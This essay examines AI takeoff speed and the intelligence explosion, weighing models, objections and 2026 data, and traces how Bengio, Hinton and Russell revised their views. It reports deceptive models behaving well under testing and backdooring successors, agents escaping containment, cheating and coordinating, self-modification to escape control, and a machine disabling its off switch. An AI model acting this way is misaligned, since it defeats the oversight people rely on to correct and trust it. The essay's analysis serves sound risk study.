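AI could also speed up its own development by designing better chips, and robots could eventually build more chip factories. Forethought treats these as two further feedback loops with longer delays. Training a new leading model takes about three months, putting a new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a factory takes years. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war, Forethought gives roughly a 50 per cent chance that progress would accelerate through software alone. The chance rises to 75 per cent if AI also does the chip research and to 90 per cent if it runs the factories as well, but the longer delays would make the acceleration start more slowly.

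In the paper's gradual scenario, only the full industrial loop is strong enough to accelerate progress, which begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up until capacity doubles every few months or faster. In a bumpier scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then stalls while industry catches up. In a rapid one, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips. The paper estimates that software could still improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, with very wide uncertainty, so it cannot rule out the rapid scenario.

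The gradual scenario is an intelligence explosion without a hard takeoff. This matters when comparing Hinton, Bengio and Russell with the rationalist writers, because a scientist could expect a takeoff of ten years and still believe in an intelligence explosion.

### Explosive growth without an asymptote

When r is above 1, capability in the simple model has a vertical asymptote, a date by which it passes every finite level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this result depends heavily on treating research as a continuous flow. In practice, AI research happens in rounds, and a better model can help with the next round only once it exists. If every round takes three months, only a limited number of rounds fit before any given date, so capability cannot become infinite by then, however much each round adds. Capability could still grow faster than any exponential.

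A vertical asymptote requires the rounds to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. When infinitely many rounds do fit, even a small fixed gain in each round is enough to produce the asymptote.

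The author doubts that developers could keep shortening the rounds indefinitely. Rewriting the instructions around a model takes seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. The paper therefore sketches an explosion in which growth starts at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI shortens the rounds, settles into a much faster exponential once the rounds cannot get any shorter, and finally levels off.

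Progress could still be very fast without the asymptote. In the example with r = 2, each doubling from the ninth onwards takes less than a month. If every round had to last at least a month and still produced one doubling, software would no longer reach an infinite value at 41 months, but it would then improve about four-thousandfold every year. The paper makes a similar point with a milder case. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would take a year.

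The same paper also argues that watching an explosion begin would teach observers only so much. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, many observers would diagnose runaway growth, but capability would not become infinite at any finite date if that pattern continued. Measuring returns over one stretch of progress can't settle what happens later either, because returns might rise or fall beyond it. In most of these models, r describes computational efficiency, or how many AI workers a given set of chips can run. The paper calls explosive growth in that number a "labour explosion". A million copies of a competent researcher are not equivalent to one researcher far beyond any human, although they could presumably also work on making AI cleverer.

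### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues against a stronger claim than the one Eth and Davidson defend. The claim is that the general intelligence of machines will undergo a sustained acceleration until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He counts Russell among its defenders, along with Good and Bostrom. He considers the claim extraordinary and thinks it needs correspondingly strong evidence, noting that curves of accelerating growth have badly misled people before. For example, a well-known model from 1960 fitted the growth of world population with a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2026.

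Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its pace only by adding more people and money. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AI researchers would face it too.

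The returns parameter already allows for this, however, and the chip example suggests a surprisingly high value. Over the 43 years, research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings, while chip capacity doubled every two years, or about 21 times. That makes r about 5, roughly what Eth and Davidson report for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. So research can become much less productive and still accelerate, if its own output supplies the extra effort. Chips have never supplied the scientists and factories needed to improve them, which is why there has been no explosion of this sort.

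Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities engineers have learned to improve. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. But whether gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in the odds of beating a given opponent. Thorstad has a stronger argument when he asks which scale, if either, tracks a machine's ability to design better machines.

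He argues from bottlenecks that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process can go at most ten times faster. That would rule out an explosion for as long as the last tenth could not be sped up, but it would still allow the tenfold speed-up that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes as dangerous.

Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher David Chalmers is harder to answer. Chalmers argued in 2010 that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems, citing the computer pioneer Alan Turing, whose designs far surpassed anything an average person could have produced. Thorstad replies that a single case, from a time when easy discoveries were still available, is no evidence about the hundredth round of self-improvement. Estimates of r have the same limitation. Eth and Davidson agree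 that r must eventually fall, and argue only that human-level AI is unlikely to be just below the limit. Thorstad also shows that Bostrom misread the history of chips when he treated decades of steady doubling as the product of roughly constant effort. These criticisms seem to weigh heavily against confidence in an unlimited explosion, without ruling out a limited one of perhaps ten doublings.

If he is right, Thorstad says, people who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe must explain how one AI system could come to dominate the world when rivals have time to catch up, how less extraordinary abilities could be enough to destroy humanity, and why people should act now if the danger is further off. He welcomes attempts to argue for the risk without an intelligence explosion, but thinks their proponents have yet to explain these points adequately.

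### Ord's doubts

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative and an early leader of effective altruism, also doubts that an explosion will happen, but he still worries about AI catastrophe. He explained why in 80,000 Hours's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. In Yudkowsky's older picture, Ord says, one program rewrites its own code until it is far ahead of everyone else. He sees the companies' current approach as more gradual. Thousands of people work alongside AI systems, which began with coding and simple experiments and may take over more of the process in time.

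Ord suspects that coding was never the main constraint. Research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running, noticing when a concept is confused and occasionally inventing a new kind of system, and he said in July that AI had not shown those abilities. Even with an AI that had them all, progress might flatten out as the problems became more complex. But he told Wiblin that nobody knows how much of this creativity the field needs. If researchers can reach very advanced AI by making small changes and keeping whatever works, growth could be explosive. He could not rule out a transformation within nine months.

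His own median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from about three years away to more than a hundred. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the pace of science. He expects a further delay between intelligence and practical competence. He compares a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who would get any entry-level job but could not yet run Apple. He thinks the missing experience might take from six months to twenty years to acquire, depending on the job. Pooling what many copies had learned would shorten this, but the copies could not gain experience of events that hadn't happened yet, such as a future recession.

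Ord nevertheless thinks that AI doing AI research would add to the danger even if it sped up progress only for a while. According to 80,000 Hours, he fears that it would help people make systems capable faster than it helped them make those systems safe, and that a scheming model might pass its aims on to the successor it designed. If five years' progress happened in one, societies could also miss the small accidents they usually learn from. And a company that would stay a year behind the leader if progress were steady might suddenly be effectively many years behind.

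### Measurements from 2026

Some data relevant to these arguments has become available since 2025, much of it from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. By June 2026 Claude was writing 80 per cent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, but the share of code that AI writes does not measure speed. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

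Thorstad's arithmetic shows how these figures can be consistent. If coding took up half of the researchers' time and Claude did 80 per cent of it instantly, with everything else unchanged, research would go about 1.67 times as fast. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do half of all the work instantly. The real relationship is more complicated, because Claude also helps with tasks other than coding and can run experiments that researchers would not otherwise have had time for. Still, a company can hand most of its coding to AI well before its overall pace doubles.

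Other measurements bear on Ord's distinction between carrying out research and directing it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. This is the division of labour Ord describes, though most of these users were presumably not doing AI research. An internal Anthropic experiment compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. Choosing a next step is part of what Ord thought might hold AI back, though it is not the same as inventing a new kind of system,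 and Claude was improving at it months before he spoke.

The most widely used outside measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes. By June 2026, according to The Next Web, the time horizon was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

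A feedback loop would shorten doubling times, but so would larger budgets and better training methods devised by people. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares the time horizon to the average time between failures that engineers measure. It could go to infinity if a system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task METR uses, and that system might still learn slowly or lack originality. Wiblin likewise lists the gap between tidy test problems and messy real work among the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Attempts to measure that gap include putting AI managers in charge of a real café and a shop, where they have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

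Forecasters have shortened their timelines as these results came in. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, originally used METR's time horizons to predict when AI could replace a company's human software engineers. In the project's *Q1 2026 timelines update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's delayed second-quarter update shortened the forecasts only slightly, but the forecasters were somewhat more confident in them because of better modelling and evidence. Ord's median of 2038 is about ten years later than Kokotajlo's, partly because Ord's milestone is more demanding.

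### Which takeoffs fit

The measurements fit a gradual start to AI research automation. AI systems became useful to researchers while they were still worse than people at much of the job, and each new generation took on more of it without any single system pulling far ahead, as one would expect from Christiano's argument. The measurements fit less well with the idea that AI would contribute little to its own development until it crossed a threshold and took off. Yudkowsky's threshold could still lie ahead, though, because in his reactor analogy k rose smoothly until the reaction became self-sustaining.

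The measurements cannot show how the process will end. Toner and colleagues found that people at their workshop could usually reconcile a surprising result with what they already believed. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress blamed a lack of general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. When AI took over another research task, those who expected fast progress saw a step towards full automation, while those who expected slow progress thought companies were automating the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and would face the harder ones later.

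The same workshop ranked research skills from engineering, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting a strategy. In July 2025 its participants knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, so the tests available then were weakest for the skills that caused the most disagreement. Toner and colleagues also warn that AI might automate AI research and still lack the data or practical trial and error it needs for work in other fields. A software explosion could then happen inside a company some time before the outside world changed much.

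Better evidence may come when AI leads nearly all the research at some company. If some tasks still resist automation, the speed-up should level off at a multiple set by the time those tasks take. If AI does almost everything but r is below 1, each doubling of software efficiency will take longer than the last, perhaps after a year of very fast progress. The doublings should keep getting shorter on a fixed supply of chips only if r is above 1. But a company in that position is unlikely to keep its supply fixed. In Anthropic's scenario for full recursive self-improvement, as The Decoder describes it, computing power is the only limit on the pace, which would give the company a strong reason to buy more chips. Outsiders would then have to separate the effect of better software from that of new hardware.

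## What Bengio and Hinton have said, and what changed their minds

Bengio and Hinton had each spent decades improving neural networks when they began to warn about them publicly, within a few weeks of each other, in the spring of 2023. At that time they mainly changed their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive, which suggests that a new view of takeoff was not their main reason for alarm. Bengio's view of takeoff changed too, but he explained it only later. Hinton said so little about takeoff before 2026 that it is hard to tell what he expected.

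### Bengio in 2016

In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, an interview for MIT Technology Review, Knight (2016) asked Bengio whether an AI might start improving itself and become hard to control. Bengio replied that researchers did not build AI that way. He said a machine-learning system takes in information slowly, from millions of examples, so it improves itself, but "very, very slowly, and in very specialized ways". He added that his algorithms were nothing like self-programming viruses.

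He was just as dismissive of the idea of sudden breakthroughs. He said nobody had suddenly found a "magical recipe", although journalists liked the story of someone in a garage with an amazing idea and companies liked to announce that AI was almost here. The impressive demonstrations came from many years of small steps, some as mundane as more data and more computing power.

Bengio gave Knight no date for human-level AI but described what was missing. Machines still needed people to label their training data, which is not how children or animals learn. They also could not understand language. His test for whether a machine understood a paragraph was whether it could answer any question about it as reasonably as a person would, and he thought the field was far from that. He agreed that people should discuss the long-term consequences of AI, but for the foreseeable future he was more worried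 about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over.

Bengio's answer on self-improvement was about the methods of 2016. The idea he rejected, a program that rewrites itself, resembles the one Yudkowsky had defended against Hanson. Bengio did not discuss an AI that does research as people do, by proposing an idea, writing the training code and running the experiment. He could therefore come to expect recursive self-improvement of this kind without retracting anything he told Knight about self-programming.

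In a LessWrong thread called *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, one reader of the interview counted Bengio among the researchers who publicly doubted that AI would soon be able to wipe out humanity. Another objected that the interview thoroughly covered whether extinction was imminent but not whether it could happen later. The objection was fair, because Bengio had given reasons to think that dangerous AI was far off and would not arrive suddenly, but no reason to think that people could control it once it came. A PhD student from Bengio's lab wrote in the thread that Bengio had already "moved on this issue" in private conversations, so his later change of mind may have been less abrupt than it looked from outside.

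### What ChatGPT changed

Bengio read Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* before publication and understood its argument that an AI's behaviour might not match human intentions, but at the time he still believed that AI research was on a good course. In his summer 2023 post *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he explains that he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away, and that the systems in his lab were so incompetent that he found it difficult to feel threatened by them. He expected society to enjoy the benefits of AI long before it faced the danger. Safety research also seemed premature to him, since AI that far in the future would probably work differently and nobody could design safeguards for it yet.

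When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. To his surprise, it had largely mastered language, which was one of the two big gaps he had described to Knight. It was weaker at slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call "system 2". GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at that too, and Bengio thought OpenAI had probably kept much the same basic design and used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. He had spent more than two years on a method that might close the remaining gap in reasoning. If more computing power could achieve this much, and his method might supply the rest, he could no longer defend an estimate of decades or centuries.

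Bengio published the new estimate twice that summer. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023), he says that ChatGPT and GPT-4 shortened his estimate from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. Counted from 2023, the old range runs from 2043 to 2123 and the new one from 2028 to 2043, so they meet only at 2043.

The FAQ calls the new range a 95 per cent confidence interval, while the later post gives it 90 per cent. If Bengio divided the remaining probability evenly between dates before and after the range, the chance of a date after 2043 was one in forty in the FAQ and one in twenty in the later post. Neither figure should carry much weight, because he does not derive them from a model, and the FAQ also says that superhuman AI could still be decades away and that he hopes it is.

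The FAQ also gives the range as the time until *superhuman* intelligence, while the later post gives it as the time until *human-level* AI. Taken literally, the same range for both leaves little room for a long takeoff between them. Bengio may have been using the terms loosely, because the FAQ calls an AI superhuman if it outperforms people on "a vast array of tasks", which is not far above most definitions of AGI. But he also had an argument, borrowed from Hinton, that the step from human-level to superhuman AI would be almost automatic.

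He began to read more widely about AI safety only after his timeline shortened. He concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable, and that he and his colleagues were racing to build such agents anyway. The FAQ has a formula for combining the probabilities of the events that lead to catastrophe, which doesn't include takeoff speed.

Bengio told much the same story three years later in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), an interview with Wiblin recorded in April. He said he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was very distant because he was working to make AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work. He said he stopped because he loved his children and because, after ChatGPT, it seemed possible that something terrible was coming. On this account, the distant date was partly an excuse, and the shorter timeline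 mattered because it took the excuse away. Bengio's 2023 post already described him as having looked the other way, which is some evidence that he hasn't tidied up the story since.

### The jump that worried Bengio most

One of Bengio's answers in the FAQ does not fit the usual description of outside researchers as gradualists. He is responding to an imagined critic who argues that limiting access to powerful AI would leave the world with fewer good AIs to fight a rogue one. Bengio agrees that many safe AIs of comparable intelligence would help, but he worries most that someone will find an algorithmic improvement and apply it with the enormous datasets and computing power already in use. The result would be "a major jump in intelligence", to a level far above either people or all other AI systems. He compares being in charge of such a system to holding dynamite.

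This scenario is a discontinuity in the strict sense, and it is close to the story Bengio mocked in 2016, in which somebody suddenly discovers the recipe. It also resembles Bostrom's point about unused hardware, since the new algorithm could immediately run on computers companies have already bought. But it doesn't require recursive self-improvement, because a human researcher could find the new algorithm.

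The jump is best read as Bengio's worst case in mid-2023, chosen partly because it defeats the critic's plan to rely on a balance of good AIs. It need not be what he expected. Elsewhere in the FAQ he suggests that minor changes to existing methods might close the remaining gap within a few years, which could happen without any break in the trend. He also thinks an AI could cause a catastrophe before it surpassed people at everything, for instance by persuading or paying them to do what it could not do itself.

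Bengio also worried about speed. He wrote that people and institutions would have a chance to adapt if the intelligence of AI systems grew slowly enough, but that if it grew too quickly, "the danger of mishaps increases greatly". He did not say what pace would be slow enough. He mentioned recursive self-improvement only in passing in the FAQ, writing that a technology smarter than its makers could create still smarter versions of itself. By June 2023 he accepted this possibility, which he had dismissed in 2016, but he had not yet estimated how fast it would happen.

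### From AGI to superintelligence in months

Bengio did so a year later in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a post from mid-2024. There he replies to people who believe that AI will reach human level and stop. To go further, he argues, an AI would only have to match the best human AI researchers, not every human ability. After training it once, its developer could run hundreds of thousands of copies, just as a single trained GPT-4 serves millions of users. The copies would work without breaks and might all belong to one company. They would build more capable AI, which would do the research better still, and the world might move from AGI to superintelligence "possibly in a matter of months".

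A takeoff of that length would be a hard one by the definition used here, though at the slow end. Bengio qualified his claim with "possibly", but he was giving a reason not to feel safe, and a real chance is enough for that. He did not discuss the returns parameter or a shortage of chips for experiments, so his argument supports a fast start to the takeoff better than it supports continued acceleration.

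He was less specific about the timeline in this post than he had been in 2023. He wrote that progress could continue at the same rate, or it could stall and AGI might take decades. Current systems reasoned and planned less well than people, and he thought the missing breakthrough would combine the knowledge of GPT-4 with the planning ability of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. He thought governments should start work on laws and treaties either way, since these can take years or decades to put in place.

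In October 2025, according to Slashdot, Bengio thought that AI capable of catastrophic harm could arrive in five to ten years, but urged people to treat three years as the relevant timeframe. The shorter figure is a safety margin for planning rather than a new forecast. In a social media post later that month, Bengio (2025) said that frontier AI could reach or surpass human level "within just a few years".

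Bengio's timeline shortened dramatically once, in the winter and spring of 2023, when the far end of his estimate fell from 100 years to 20. Since then he has mainly become less inclined to expect a long wait. His mid-2023 estimate of five to 20 years means 2028 to 2043, and his late-2025 estimate of five to ten years means about 2030 to 2035, so the far end moved eight years earlier and the near end two years later. The two estimates also refer to different milestones, the first to superhuman intelligence and the second to AI dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

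### Hinton's dates

Hinton's timeline changed in a similar way, but he had been pessimistic about controlling AI for longer. In 2015 he told The New Yorker, for its profile of Bostrom, that he did not expect AI of the kind Bostrom feared before 2070. He also said that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, and that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. He admitted that he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

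When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that until recently he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence. In April 2025 he told CBS News there was a good chance it would come in 10 years or less.

The 2025 remark is compatible with the earlier estimate, although it seems to shorten the timeline again. Someone who expects AI to surpass people in 5 to 20 years can also think there is a good chance of it happening within ten. In August 2025, Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that 5 to 20 years was a reasonable bet. If he meant the range literally, it had moved slightly later, from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045, but he was more likely repeating a round figure for a date he knew to be very uncertain. Either way, his large revision, like Bengio's,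 happened in early 2023. Hastings-Woodhouse reports "as little as five years" for both men, which matches the near end of this range but omits the other fifteen years.

### Digital copies that learn together

Hinton's second reason for changing his mind concerned how intelligent AI could become. In his last years at Google he had been working on analog computers, which, like brains, exploit the physical quirks of their own components. Such machines could use far less electricity than digital ones, but whatever one learned would depend on its particular hardware, so nobody could copy it exactly to another. For most of his career Hinton had assumed that artificial networks would improve as they became more like brains. In talks and interviews that spring, he said he had come to suspect that digital networks already learned better than brains in at least one respect.

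The advantage comes from copying. A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that determine how strongly its units affect one another. A developer can load the same parameters onto a thousand computers and give each a different part of the internet to train on. Each copy computes how its parameters should change to predict its own part better. The computers then average these changes and every copy applies the result, so each copy learns something from all thousand parts although it has trained on only one.

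People cannot do this, because no two brains are wired the same way, so one person's connection strengths would be meaningless in another's brain. They have to put what they know into words. Bengio, who credits Hinton with the argument, says speech carries about 39 bits of information a second. A network with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds 16 trillion bits. Reading them aloud at 39 bits a second would take about 13,000 years, whereas a connection carrying 100 billion bits a second could send them in under three minutes.

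The comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage. A scientist can explain a discovery in a few pages to others who already know the field, without transmitting everything in her brain. Copying has a bigger advantage for skills that are hard to put into words, such as diagnosing a patient from thousands of half-remembered cases. It also works best between networks with the same design, as Yudkowsky had pointed out when Hanson asked why AI innovations would not spread freely.

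Hinton's argument is mainly about how far AI can go. Bengio concluded from it that a machine using only the principles of human intelligence would "automatically" become superhuman, because it would combine them with exact calculation and much faster communication. If so, there is no reason for progress to pause at human level, but it wouldn't necessarily speed up there either. Developers already train large models on many computers that pool their changes, so faster communication has been contributing to the existing trend for years. It could shorten a takeoff if copies of a model also pooled what they learned on the job, as Ord suggested.

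Hinton also took self-modification seriously. On the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in October 2023, he said that AI systems might escape human control by writing computer code to modify themselves. He was describing a way to lose control and gave no rate of improvement, so the remark is almost no evidence of how fast he expected takeoff to be, though it resembles Yudkowsky's idea of a self-rewriting AI. A system might change its code to remove a restriction without becoming any cleverer, or it might make itself a little cleverer and then stall, as Eurisko did.

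### What they said in 2026

Goldman (2026) reported in January that Bengio's latest research had improved his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". The research comes from LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025, which is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI. Developers train today's chatbots first to predict what people would write and then to give answers people like. Bengio instead wants to train a model with no goals of its own to estimate which statements are true, and then use it to block dangerous actions by other AI systems. In April he told 80,000 Hours that about eight months of mathematical work had turned his intuitions into precise conditions under which such a system would be safe.

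Bengio was more optimistic because he thought he had found a technical way to prevent unintended loss of control, the danger he had discovered in 2023. He therefore came to think that a small group using AI to establish a dictatorship was probably a greater danger. His timeline was no longer than before. In the same interview he said that nobody knew how much time was left, so LawZero was planning a rough early version of the solution that companies could use if the better one came too late.

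When Wiblin asked Bengio which common practice at AI companies seemed craziest, he replied, "Please don't use an untrusted AI system to design the next generation". Advanced models can often tell when they are being tested, he said, so a deceptive model might behave well until its developers trusted it with their research. It could then hide a backdoor in its successor's code, which might be too complicated for people to check. This could happen in a single generation, even if AI research didn't speed up. Bengio described AI research by AI mainly as a problem of trust, and gave no takeoff speed.

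He was gloomier by the autumn. Bengio began his 11 September post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, with a series of recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped containment to cheat at their tasks, tried to avoid detection and worked together towards goals nobody had given them. A few days later, in BNN Bloomberg's *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), he called for guardrails like those on nuclear arms. He was now arguing from what existing systems had already done, evidence he did not have in 2023.

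On 28 September Bengio and Hinton published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper about takeoff. Its 22 authors also include the chief scientist of OpenAI, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who wrote the Forethought paper on the returns parameter. The paper warns that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). The paper also mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. One company might then be able to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

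Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, describes a scenario from the paper in which a year's worth of advances takes weeks. The length of the resulting takeoff depends on how far AI has to advance. Suppose getting from human level to far beyond it would take ten years at the old pace. If a year's progress took four weeks, the whole takeoff would last about nine months, which is roughly a hard takeoff. If three years' progress took six months, which also fits the paper's description, the takeoff would last twenty months and give governments at least some time to respond.

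The paper calls an intelligence explosion far from certain. Limited computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs could each prevent one, and Eth and Davidson had examined much the same obstacles. The paper still asks governments to require more information about automated AI research and to prepare ways to slow or pause it, because it might be too late to act once an explosion had begun.

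A signature on a paper with 21 other authors is weaker evidence of someone's views than what they say themselves. Hinton and Bengio must have thought the scenario plausible enough to warn about, but they may not think it likely, and neither necessarily chose the numbers. The estimate of millions of researchers had appeared in earlier work by Eth and Davidson. The paper is consistent with what Bengio wrote on his own in 2024. It is also the clearest sign that Hinton takes a very fast takeoff seriously, since his better-known warnings have been about jobs, cyberattacks, biological weapons and machines that outsmart people, none of which requires such a takeoff.

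### Which beliefs moved

Both men changed their timelines when they became publicly alarmed, and both said that the change mattered. The connection is especially clear in Bengio's case. He read Russell's argument about control in 2019 and carried on as before, but he accepted much the same argument in 2023, after human-level AI had come to seem decades closer. Hinton had already doubted since at least 2015 that people could control something more intelligent than themselves. He changed his mind about when such AI would arrive and about whether digital networks were inferior to brains.

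Takeoff speed played a smaller part. Within months of becoming alarmed, Bengio did name a sudden jump as his greatest fear. But when he explained why he had changed his mind, he wrote about ChatGPT, his timeline, Hinton's argument about digital hardware and the lack of any method of control. His argument for a takeoff of months came a year later. He probably expects a faster takeoff than he did in 2016, though in 2016 he was talking about the machines of the time and may not have considered what a human-level AI would do next.

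Hinton can't be compared in the same way, because in interviews before 2026 he gave dates for when AI would surpass people but didn't say how long the period after that would last. People who describe him as expecting a slow takeoff are adding their own assumption.

**Yoshua Bengio**

| Date | Timeline | Takeoff speed | Jump | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | No date; much more science needed | No clear statement | Nobody has suddenly found a recipe | Not how researchers build AI; very slow and specialised |
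| Before ChatGPT, as recalled in 2023 | 20 to 100 years, or "decades to centuries" | No clear statement | No clear statement | No clear statement |
| Mid-2023 | 5 to 20 years, with 95% confidence for superhuman AI and 90% for human-level AI | No figure; slow growth would let society adapt | The scenario that concerns him most | Superhuman AI could create smarter versions of itself |
| Mid-2024 | Unknown; could be soon or take decades | Possibly months from AGI to superintelligence | No clear statement | Copies of an AI researcher could build better AI, which speeds up research again |
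| October 2025 | 5 to 10 years for AI that could cause catastrophe; plan for 3 | No clear statement | No clear statement | No clear statement |
| April 2026 | Nobody knows how much time is left | No clear statement | No clear statement | Companies should not let untrusted AI design its successor |
| September 2026, with 21 co-authors | Months-long AI research projects perhaps automated by mid-2028 | Years of progress in months or less, possible but far from certain | No clear statement | Could set off an intelligence explosion |

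**Geoffrey Hinton**

| Date | Timeline | Takeoff speed | Jump | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Not before 2070 | No clear statement | No clear statement | No clear statement |
| Before 2023, as recalled in May 2023 | 30 to 50 years or longer | No clear statement | No clear statement | No clear statement |
| 2023 | 5 to 20 years, without much confidence | No clear statement | No clear statement | Systems might escape control by modifying their own code |
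| 2025 | A good chance within 10 years (April); 5 to 20 years (August) | No clear statement | No clear statement | No clear statement |
| September 2026, with 21 co-authors | Months-long AI research projects perhaps automated by mid-2028 | Years of progress in months or less, possible but far from certain | No clear statement | Could set off an intelligence explosion |

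## Russell's argument and its view of speed

Stuart Russell raised the alarm while he still thought human-level AI was probably many decades away, whereas Bengio and Hinton did so when it began to look close. Since 1995, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig had ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which reached no firm conclusion. The third edition, published in 2010, described Good's intelligence explosion and cited Yudkowsky. By 2013, Russell recalls in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), he had come to think that the section's question might be the most important one facing humanity.

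That November he tried the idea out on a mostly retired audience at a south London art museum. He asked them to imagine that an alien civilisation had announced that it would arrive in 30 to 50 years. There would be pandemonium, he said, yet hardly anyone was reacting to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI. The next spring Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, used the same comparison in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), an article in The Independent about the film *Transcendence*. They wrote that "an explosive transition is possible" and credited Good with the idea. They also complained that little serious research on the risks was being done outside a few non-profit institutes, and named MIRI as one of them.

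### What goes wrong with a fixed objective

Later in 2014 Russell set out his argument on Edge, an online forum for essays by scientists. *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a notice from CSER, the Cambridge centre on existential risk that he advised, quotes his view of the burden of proof. Russell held that it was enough to argue convincingly for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" that AI would end the world, without proving that it would.

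Russell makes his argument most fully in *Human Compatible*. Engineers give a machine an objective, and the machine chooses whatever actions it expects will achieve that objective. But nobody can write down everything people care about. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too. Russell credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with seeing by 1960 that machines would raise the same problem.

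In the 2014 essay, Russell wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables will often push those its objective omits to extreme values. The book gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible, and the car does 180 miles an hour. If the passenger adds the speed limit, the car accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through the traffic. Engineers can keep adding considerations until the car drives like a skilled person, because one car affects only its surroundings and they can test it in simulators first.

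Russell argues that people could not control a superintelligent machine that acts on the whole world. Suppose someone asks it to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the biomedical literature, and within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. People could not count on switching it off. Even a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, with no survival instinct, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. Money and computing power are also useful for almost any objective. Russell concludes that when such a machine's goal conflicts with ours, the machine achieves its goal.

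None of these steps includes a date or a rate. The argument depends on capability, because a better optimiser pushes the things left out of its objective further and is harder to stop. Russell thinks the harm starts well below human level. He argues that the fairly simple algorithms that choose social media posts have made people's views more extreme, because people with extreme views click more predictably. He also expects machines that are superhuman only at, say, biomedical research or corporate planning to raise many of the same issues before any machine is superhuman at everything.

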